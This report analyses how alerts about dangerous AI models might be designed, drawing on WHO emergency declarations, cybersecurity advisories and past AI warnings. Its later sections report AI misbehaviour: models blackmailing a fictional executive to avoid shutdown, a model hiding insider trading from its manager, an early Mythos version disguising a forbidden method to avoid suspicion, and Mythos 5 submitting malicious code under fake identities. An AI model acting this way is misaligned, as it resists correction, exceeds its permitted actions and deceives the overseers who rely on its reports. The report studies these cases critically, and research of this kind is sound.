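*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* examines 101 statements that ten emergency committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Committees treated similar facts inconsistently. The H1N1 committee supported a declaration despite gaps in the evidence, while the 2016 Zika committee cited gaps in the evidence as a reason to declare an emergency. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease first found in the Middle East, decided against an emergency partly because nobody had established that the disease was spreading between people. The COVID-19 committee knew that the virus was spreading between people but still did not recommend a declaration at first.

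The oddest case is the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary and accepted that cases in Uganda were international spread, yet it advised against a declaration because it judged that formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month later, after a case appeared in Goma, a city of two million, the committee advised a declaration. Members also said that declaring an emergency would make the world "take notice".

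Neither of these arguments is in the definition, but both are reasonable. The committee was asking whether an alarm would do more good than harm, which is the question behind the cost-loss rule. The written criteria cover only the danger, so committees had to weigh the alarm's benefits and harms unofficially. WHO would probably get more consistent decisions by adding that question to the criteria than by telling committees to ignore it.

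An earlier study by Mullen and colleagues of 66 statements found that committees often didn't explain which criteria an event met. That has improved. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three criteria in substance. However, it gave no such account when it advised ending the emergency in 2023.

These studies are better evidence of how committees explain their decisions than of how they make them. A statement is a short public summary, so two committees could reason the same way and write it up differently. The same fact can also justify opposite conclusions in different outbreaks. Still, if the published reasons don't distinguish outbreaks that were declared emergencies from those that weren't, outsiders can't tell good judgment from political pressure.

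In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) examined the Annex 2 questions, which serve as the reporting criteria, and concluded that more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who apply them could improve reporting.

### The argument for a middle level

Many critics of these decisions blame the system, which lets WHO declare only a global emergency or nothing. They want an intermediate alert, like an amber traffic light. Stocking's panel suggested one in 2015, and during COVID-19 Tedros, the emergency committee, the United States, France and Germany all raised the idea. An amber alert would be less serious, so WHO could issue it earlier, with less evidence and less damage to the affected country's trade.

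Wenham and colleagues think a graded alert would make things worse. WHO would need indicators to separate the levels, and good data are scarce early in an outbreak. Governments that now lobby against a declaration would lobby against the move from amber to red, and many outbreaks would get stuck at amber. They point to the color-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced after September 11, which spent its last five years at yellow and never reached green. In Somalia in 2011, a five-phase hunger scale seems to have made the lower phases look normal, and there was little response until the top phase, famine, was reached. The United Nations has three levels for humanitarian emergencies, and only the highest has been shown to speed up the response.

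Another option is to declare a regional emergency. Wenham and colleagues object that this would give a false sense of security to distant countries, which often have the money and supplies the region needs. *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes how the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention created a similar power to declare continental emergencies. It first used this power for mpox in August 2024, a day before WHO's declaration. The 2026 Ebola outbreak illustrates the appeal of a regional declaration. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reported that the committee rated the risk as high in the region and low globally. However, WHO's only formal alarm was a global one.

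The examples of failed scales are less damning than they look. The terrorism alert told people to worry without telling them what to do, and it had no natural end. Tsunami centers also use several levels, and these work tolerably well because a watch means "prepare", a warning means "evacuate", and the next message is due within the hour. An amber health alert might work if it triggered something specific, such as emergency funds or a shipment of tests, and lapsed after a few weeks. (Laboratory research on graded alarms bears on this too.)

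Events in March 2020 support both sides. Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11. The word had no legal force, but people took it as an escalation, and many governments acted only then. Wenham and colleagues see this as proof that a PHEIC carries too little weight. The reaction also suggests that governments respond to a second, stronger signal, which is roughly what supporters of levels want.

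### The pandemic emergency

In 2024, governments added a level above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society. Because high risk is enough for the first three conditions, WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

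The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. The Ebola outbreak was the first new emergency under the amended rules. Tedros determined in May and again in August that it was not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The new level doesn't give WHO a way to express concern before it is ready to declare a PHEIC, so the January 2020 committee would have faced the same choice. It may help indirectly, because a PHEIC is now WHO's second-highest alarm, and an official who can say "this is not a pandemic emergency" may find it easier to declare one early. But governments far from the outbreak could take the same statement as a reason to do nothing.

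### Rules for reporting and judgment for alarms

An AI monitor could borrow WHO's separation of reporting from public alarm. A confidential report that comes to nothing wastes a few hours of work and does little harm to anyone's credibility. Suppose investigating a report costs 0.1 units and could prevent a loss of 100. The cost-loss rule then justifies reporting when the chance of danger is as low as 0.1%, compared with 5% for the public alert in the earlier example. Written criteria suit this stage well because they can list the events a developer must report and set deadlines, and an outsider can check afterwards whether the developer complied. If some events always require a report, the developer also no longer gets to judge whether those events are worth reporting. Some AI frameworks have already borrowed this kind of list.

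Deciding whether to issue an alert takes more judgment, because nobody can list in advance every behavior that will matter. When Cohere saw a Qwen model try to reach a Chinese server, a rule could have required a report within a day. But people who understood the test would have had to decide whether the attempt was extraordinary and whether a public alert would help. WHO's experience suggests that such a group should have to answer the same published questions each time, including whether an alert would help. One named person should then make the decision and publish the group's advice, even when overruling it. This process wouldn't prevent bad decisions, but it would make inconsistent ones easier to spot.

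Developers have much the same reason as countries to keep quiet. At the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022, David Heymann, an epidemiologist, said that some countries had failed to report infections under the older regulations because they wanted to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies. Annex 2 treats likely trade restrictions as a reason to report an event, even though they also give the government concerned a reason to hide it. Similarly, a developer that reports a break-in by its model risks losing customers to rivals that have looked less carefully.

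WHO tries to limit the harm countries face for reporting honestly. It keeps most early reports confidential, and in May 2026 it publicly thanked both governments for their frankness and told other countries not to close their borders or restrict trade. It can't enforce that advice, and governments have often ignored it in past emergencies. A monitor could likewise promise confidentiality for early reports and credit developers that come forward. Like WHO, it should accept information from other sources and hear the developer's response without letting this delay the decision.

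Disease alerts and AI alerts differ in what the public should do next. WHO argues that border closures don't help and can do harm by pushing travelers onto unmonitored routes, so it can oppose them in defense of both public health and the reporting country's economy. The best protection from a dangerous AI model may be for customers to stop using it, which is the loss its developer fears. A monitor can limit that loss by naming the affected version and the risky uses, so that customers don't abandon everything the company sells. But it can't promise a developer that reporting a problem won't hurt its business without weakening the alert.

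## Cybersecurity advisories: warnings tied to evidence and a fix

Cybersecurity warnings usually name the affected version of a product and tell its users how to protect themselves. Security teams receive far more of these warnings than they can act on, so the field has spent years working out which ones are urgent. CISA, the US cyberdefense agency, keeps a short list of flaws that attackers have already exploited and that can be fixed. Researchers who discover a new flaw normally tell the vendor first and publish later. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery about encryption that fitted neither practice well, and the announcement became a test of what a warning can achieve without public evidence.

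### Tens of thousands of flaws

The CVE program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw a number. It published about 40,000 in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025, or more than 130 a day. Researchers have seen attackers exploit only about 6% of all numbered flaws. A team that treated every flaw as an emergency would waste most of its time and might start dismissing warnings as readily as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

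The usual way to rank flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". In version 3.1, which many organizations still use, the base score is normally the sum of one number for how easy the flaw is to exploit and another for how much damage an attack would do. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a computer, without a password or any mistake by the victim, gets 3.89 for ease and 5.87 for damage, which add up to 9.76 and round up to 9.8. If the attacker needs access to the computer itself and has to get its user to open a file, the score falls to 7.8.

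This calculation does not include the likelihood of an attack. In the cost-loss rule, CVSS is a rough measure of the loss L, but the decision to issue an alert also requires the probability p. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates p as the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, using machine learning on data such as published attack code and past attacks.

FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both systems, compared them on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of these during the month.

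| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws selected | Share of exploited flaws caught | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 96% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 35% |

If a team had fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, 96% of the flaws it fixed would have had no recorded exploitation, compared with 97% if it had picked flaws at random. EPSS did far better, although it missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. The comparison probably overstates how well EPSS performs, because FIRST can only count attacks that sensors detect. For example, if a spy agency quietly uses a flaw against three embassies, EPSS is unlikely to predict the attack, and FIRST's data is unlikely to include it.

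### CISA's catalog of exploited flaws

CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in November 2021. It lists a flaw only if three conditions hold:

- The flaw has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

Failed attacks and attacks on decoy computers count as exploitation, but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing a demonstration of how an attack would work don't.

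The directive that created the catalog gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA can set other deadlines. It has often allowed three weeks, but in July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix networking equipment. Companies and local governments can ignore the deadlines, though many use the catalog to decide what to fix first. The catalog had nearly 1,500 entries by the end of 2025. CISA added about 245 of them that year, roughly one for every 200 new CVE numbers.

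With these conditions, CISA issues very few false alarms, because it lists a flaw only after attacks have begun. It still makes occasional mistakes. In December 2023 it removed an entry for a D-Link router after the supposed flaw turned out not to exist. The bigger drawback is that the first victims get no warning. VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own larger list, looked at flaws it first learned were under attack in the first half of 2025. For about a third of them, the attacks had begun by the day the CVE program published the flaw.

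Listing seems to speed up repairs, but it is hard to say by how much. Bitsight, a security ratings company, reported in 2024 that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. That gap exaggerates the catalog's effect, since listed flaws also get more press coverage and vendor attention. Bitsight also found that federal agencies were more than 50% more likely than other organizations to meet CISA's deadlines. This is better evidence that a binding deadline helps, because both groups faced the same listed flaws. CISA's own figures from 2023 were modest, with agencies fixing listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems.

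In the most urgent cases, CISA can issue an emergency directive, a one-off order to federal civilian agencies about a specific threat. It can require agencies to stop using a product altogether, while a catalog entry typically requires them to install an update. In December 2020, CISA learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network management program. SolarWinds had not finished its fix, so CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions by noon the next day.

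### Telling the vendor first

Most flaws reach the public through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and sets a deadline, the vendor prepares a fix, and the finder publishes when the fix is ready or the deadline passes. The table compares three well-known policies.

| Organization | Usual time before publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | 45 days | Shorter or longer in special cases, such as attacks already under way |
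| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw finders | 90 days, plus 30 for users to update if the vendor meets the deadline | 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw; up to 14 extra days if a fix is almost ready |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers | 120 days | About three weeks if the vendor never replies |

If the vendor does nothing, the finder publishes anyway, ideally with advice on how users can protect themselves. Vendors object because publishing the flaw also helps attackers. In January 2015, Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A Microsoft security manager complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha". Google added the 14-day extension the next month.

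Deadlines appear to work mainly through the threat of publication. As of mid-2019, vendors had fixed about 96% of Project Zero's reported flaws before it published the details. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in a 2010 study that vendors were about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. The public can also learn of a problem before the deadline. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it names the vendor, product and deadline within a week of reporting a flaw but keeps technical details private.

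The system is under the most strain when one flaw affects many vendors. In June 2017, Project Zero told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most of the world's processors. The flaws were made public in January 2018, several days earlier than planned, because outsiders had worked out much about them from changes to the Linux operating system. Intel had told some customers, including Chinese companies, but not the US government, which learned of the flaws from the news.

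### The encryption warnings of December 2026

The US government was the first to hear about the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. In a joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. There was no single vendor to tell, since the affected algorithms could be in many products.

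The public had already heard part of the story in a confusing order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" encryption standards |
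| December 2 | The NSA urges operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption |
| December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say there is no immediate and widespread threat |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies back the NSA's call |
| December 3 | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirms the discovery |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say that they made the discoveries |

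Anthropic had handled its November result more conventionally. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government, then published it for others to check. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Two days later, the government was urging everyone to adopt those standards faster. The agencies didn't say whether they were referring to the same research, and for a day readers could reasonably have thought that the recommended remedy was what had been broken.

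Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms currently in use and was separate from Anthropic's November paper. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

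Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented the two American messages as a disagreement between the government and its own NSA. They are compatible, and the NSA had signed both. Replacing encryption takes years, and the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this situation. An organization is already late if

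time the data must stay secret + time to replace the encryption > time until attackers can break it

A foreign ministry that needs ten years of secrecy and four years to replace its systems should start now even if the attack is thirteen years away. A person logging in to a bank has much less to worry about, because they can change their password long before then. The agencies could have avoided a lot of confusion by explaining this difference in the same message.

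### How markets reacted

Cryptocurrencies depend on the kind of cryptography that was in doubt, and their prices fell at once. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reported that bitcoin dropped almost 14% on December 3 before recovering a little. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, opened only 0.6% lower. The next evening, bitcoin lost about 10% more in half an hour. By Saturday morning, the total value of cryptocurrencies had fallen by $203 billion in a day and more than $420 billion in a week, according to Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026).

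After the companies released their joint statement later that day, Bitcoin rose from a low of about $41,400 to $44,600, according to CoinDesk figures cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). It was still down about 25% for the week.

The fall had causes other than the alert's poor wording. Many investors had borrowed to buy, and falling prices forced them to sell. A rumor also spread that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers on the relevant mathematics, though two OpenAI researchers denied it. Some of the fear was justified. An analyst at Standard Chartered, a British bank, estimated that about 2 million bitcoins sat in wallets whose public keys were already exposed, which would be vulnerable if someone learned to derive the private keys from the public ones. Within hours of the NSA's warning, the owners of four wallets untouched since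 bitcoin's first year moved their coins to more secure addresses, which is the kind of response an alert is meant to prompt.

### What an alert can do when nobody can check it

People could act on the December warning without knowing which algorithms were weak, because its main advice was to move to the post-quantum standards. They had more trouble deciding what to do first. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected the guesses that were circulating the next day. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might do as a stopgap.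 If Valsorda is right, a bank that can't upgrade this year could switch some systems to RSA, but if the weakness also affects RSA, the bank would pay for the switch and get no protection.

Secrecy may also have protected less than the companies hoped. If Valsorda guessed correctly, attackers learned within a day where to look. A wrong guess would have hurt defenders rather than attackers.

Outsiders did have some reasons to believe the warning. Two competing companies said they had found weaknesses separately, and the NCSC called the discovery valid, although it had heard about it from the Americans. The companies also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, and outsiders can partly verify it by checking which encryption a server supports. The NCSC, however, called for urgent action but referred organizations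 to its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. A reader judging the danger by what insiders did would have reached two quite different answers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, since neither affected any system in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours. If an attack had to stay secret, the company could prove it was real without revealing the method by breaking a key that outside cryptographers had created. But this test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it works only if the attack is already practical. The blog post notes that subtler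 improvements are much harder to verify, even with a computer-checked proof, because experts still have to confirm that the theorem states what it is supposed to.

A simpler safeguard is to publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence now and the evidence itself later. Readers have to trust the alert at first, but they can eventually check that the evidence existed when the alert was issued and hasn't changed since. An AI monitor could do the same with logs that would help attackers or expose private data.

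Nobody knows how an alert that people can't check affects their response to the next one. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 studies of on-screen security warnings. None tested whether the effects lasted or formally measured whether people's trust matched the warnings' reliability. If no attack follows the December announcement, some people will conclude that the faster upgrades worked and others that the companies exaggerated, and neither side will be able to prove it without the details.

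### Dangers without a remedy

CISA's three conditions are easy to apply to AI. A monitor that followed them would name the model and version, cite evidence that the model had caused or attempted harm outside a test, and tell users what to do. It would issue few alerts, and hardly any would be false. It would have issued no alert about the Qwen model that tried to contact a Chinese server, because that happened in a test and nobody had established the cause.

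Waiting for real-world harm before issuing a warning is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, since attackers usually hit some victims before others and a warning can protect the rest. It makes much less sense when the first incident could be a disaster, so in those cases a monitor should accept strong test evidence instead.

The need for a remedy is a harder problem. A customer can stop using the model, just as CISA's catalog entries tell agencies to stop using a product if there is no fix. That doesn't help people threatened by someone else's copy. If criminals have downloaded an open-weight model that is good at breaking into hospital networks, the hospitals can't switch it off. Customers also have no control over a model that its developer is still running privately.

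If nobody can act on an alert, it prevents no loss, so the cost-loss rule doesn't justify issuing it even when the danger is certain. But somebody can usually do something. The hospitals could disconnect old equipment, and researchers could start building a defense. The first advice may be crude, but it can improve. When Meltdown and Spectre became public, the CERT Coordination Center first said the solution was to replace the processor. It soon changed this to installing updates, which people could actually do.

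A monitor that finds a danger with no remedy should therefore first tell those who might create one, usually the developer and the government. It could name the model publicly within a week, as Project Zero does with software, and publish the rest by a fixed date. Ninety days may be too short to retrain a model, but a developer can restrict access to its own service within hours, so the first deadline should be for restricting access. If the monitor promised to wait for a full fix, the developer could prevent the alert by never completing the fix.

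## Whether past warnings about AI were false alarms

CISA could delete its entry for the D-Link router once it learned that the flaw did not exist, but past warnings about AI are harder to judge. Skeptics often list several of these warnings as false alarms. People use that term for at least four situations, however, and in two of those, whoever gave the warning made no mistake.

### Four kinds of false alarm

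| Kind | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | The model never did what the warning said it did | Logs or a repeat test reveal a fault in the setup |
| Overreading | The model did it, but the behavior meant less than the warning implied | The behavior disappears when testers change details of the scenario, or is just as common in a harmless version |
| Justified warning | The danger was likely enough to deserve a warning, but no harm followed | Records from the time support the estimated probability, and harm follows similar warnings about as often as predicted |
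| Averted harm | People heeded the warning and prevented the harm | Harm reaches those who ignored the warning, or attackers try and fail |

A monitor that made a wrong measurement should repair its test, and one that read too much into its results should interpret or describe them more carefully. A justified warning that came to nothing is not a reason to raise the threshold, since most warnings of unlikely dangers can be expected to come to nothing. A warning that helped avert harm is a success. Calling all four cases "false alarms" is unfair to careful monitors, because many people, like those in the tornado survey, take the term to mean a warning without good cause.

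A false alarm is hardest to tell from a warning that averted harm, because nothing happens in either case. For example, programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 bug in software that stored years as two digits, and very little broke on January 1. The repairs appear to have averted harm, but some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. The comparison doesn't show how much, because those countries may have depended less on computers or benefited from software that others had fixed.

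### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text, but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

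OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 never called the model too dangerous to release. That phrase came from press coverage such as Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which the Independent published the next day. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) still quoted it as OpenAI's own declaration.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. OpenAI (2019) said in August that malicious use of the second-largest version could change its plan, but it released the full model in November. By then, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know of every threat. The original measurement held up fairly well. People in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

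Withholding GPT-2 probably didn't prevent much harm. Other developers had released larger models since August, and if withholding GPT-2 had been preventing a surge of fake news, some should have appeared after those releases, though three months is a short time to judge by. OpenAI may also have overestimated the demand for a model that usually needed several attempts to produce a good passage.

On balance, this warning was justified, because a nine-month delay did little harm and even a small chance of large-scale disinformation could outweigh that harm. The publicity is harder to defend. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work,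 and that somebody had to create them.

### LaMDA

In June 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine published an edited conversation in which LaMDA's answers mentioned feelings and a fear of being switched off. Google said it had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It fired him in July.

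LaMDA did produce those answers, so the measurement was right. But a model trained on human writing can easily write about feelings, and one of Lemoine's questions assumed that LaMDA was sentient and would want more people at Google to know it. When the writer Janelle Shane asked another model, GPT-3, a similar question with "squirrel" in place of "sentient", it answered fluently as a squirrel.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of reading too much into the evidence. The conversation was very weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient, although nobody can prove that it was not, because no accepted test exists. Unlike an alert, Lemoine's claim also did not warn of any danger to the public.

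### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic said it had seen no such behavior in real use. The BBC had covered an earlier version of the test under a headline saying that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed, and mentioned only in the article itself that the company was fictional.

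The 96% blackmail rate was too high to be due to chance, but its implications for ordinary use are much less clear. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic had acknowledged in its supplementary materials. The model might also have been playing the part the story seemed to call for. One of Anthropic's follow-up results counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in about 7% when its reasoning treated it as a test.

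No well-documented case of a model blackmailing someone outside a test seems to be public. This could mean that people read too much into the test result, or that the warning led developers to reduce the behavior, since Anthropic has published research on how it did so in its models. Older models could help decide between these explanations. If companies used them widely as email agents and they never blackmailed anyone either, the new training can't explain the lack of cases.

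### The critique of scheming research

Summerfield and colleagues compare the wider body of research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. In the ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers treated such moments as proof that apes could use language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything a chimpanzee named Nim signed and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

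The critique finds similar faults in the AI studies, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. GPT-4 became notorious for hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that blocks bots, and for pretending to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Many studies also lack a control. In one, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly. When the models did so, the researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but these models might simply have been following instructions.

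The cover story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. A model ordered both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down will sometimes keep working. If researchers instead told it to recommend one dessert and then said another was better, it might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. The critique also objects to describing models in terms of human intentions, as in one paper that used forms of the word "pretend" 137 times.

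Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that models scheme, but they worry that unreliable studies will discredit the whole field. They don't measure any loss of trust. Some people object that the stakes are too high to wait for rigorous evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers should assess evidence the same way however serious the possible consequences, though they accept that publishing early is sometimes worthwhile.

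Under the cost-loss rule, a larger possible loss lowers the probability at which a monitor should warn, but it doesn't justify reporting a higher probability. A monitor can honestly issue a warning while saying that it thinks the danger is unlikely. The critique also weakens claims about how often a model will misbehave more than it weakens claims about what the model can do, because one contrived scenario is enough to show that a model can write a convincing blackmail threat.

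### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organizations, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) reported that the company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. That was closer to the truth than the same phrase had been in 2019, but Anthropic had not ruled out a later release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that no company yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse, and that Anthropic hoped to release such models once it had them.

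Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) later compared severity ratings for published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

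Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings while maintainers had fixed only 202. This comparison probably makes Anthropic's record look worse than it is. About 2,100 reports were still waiting for a fix, and by May Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request.

Experts disagreed about how much difference Mythos made. AISI found that it succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. But AISI's simulated networks lacked many real-world defenses, and it concluded only that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding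 flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. A researcher with early access said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years".

No wave of attacks had followed by the summer. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Garrity concluded that AI's role in finding flaws had been overhyped, though the risk was not imaginary. The figure is a poor test of Anthropic's warning, which was about what attackers would do with a model like Mythos. Researchers trying to get flaws fixed had found many of the 1,061, and a successful defense would also keep the rate of attacks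 on those flaws low. A better test would count attacks on flaws that the attackers themselves had found with AI.

Many organizations did heed the warning. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reported that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), security consultants said that company boards were now listening and that clients were rethinking how they choose which flaws to fix. But by late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. Patching therefore can't explain much of the quiet that spring, although keeping the model away from attackers might.

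Anthropic released a version with added safeguards about two months after the announcement. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus (2026) saw the same "scare, hype, release" routine as in 2019 and noted that the company's valuation had risen in between. The release doesn't show that the warning was false, because Anthropic had said it was waiting for safeguards. It would be better evidence to know whether those safeguards keep out determined attackers.

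The warning looks justified so far, though the severity ratings were too high. It is too early to say how much harm it prevented, because attacks on a flaw are often discovered months or years after the flaw is disclosed.

### Whether the warnings were modest, and whether they came true

People who defend these warnings often say they were more modest than critics remember. That is true of GPT-2 and mostly true of the blackmail tests, since Anthropic described the limits of its scenario. It isn't true of Lemoine, who made a strong claim on weak evidence. Mythos falls in between, because Anthropic set a condition for releasing the model but also spoke of severe consequences. Careful wording is only a partial defense, because a developer that withholds a model after 2019 can predict the headlines and could say in the first sentence of its announcement what it is not claiming.

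Another defense is that behavior first seen in tests later appeared outside them. The record is mixed:

- **GPT-2:** The fear was about misuse by people, and it eventually came true to some extent. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence operations, including some from Russia and China, had used its newer models to write posts, though they attracted little attention.
- **LaMDA:** Later models also claimed to be conscious, and If Anyone Builds It's *The Lemoine Effect* quotes instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to stop their models from making confident claims either way. Hearing the same claim from more models is not evidence that it is true.
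- **Blackmail:** There is no documented case outside tests, but deception is a different matter. In an earlier experiment, a model made a trade using inside information and then hid this from its manager. The Decoder describes something similar during Anthropic's internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview. It obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion.
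- **Mythos:** The hacking skill clearly works on real software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. Large-scale misuse has not been established.

Anthropic had also warned partners, with less publicity, not to leave Mythos Preview unsupervised where its actions could do harm that was hard to reverse. A later model's behavior soon gave them reason to heed that warning. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during an evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. Anthropic called the behavior severe.

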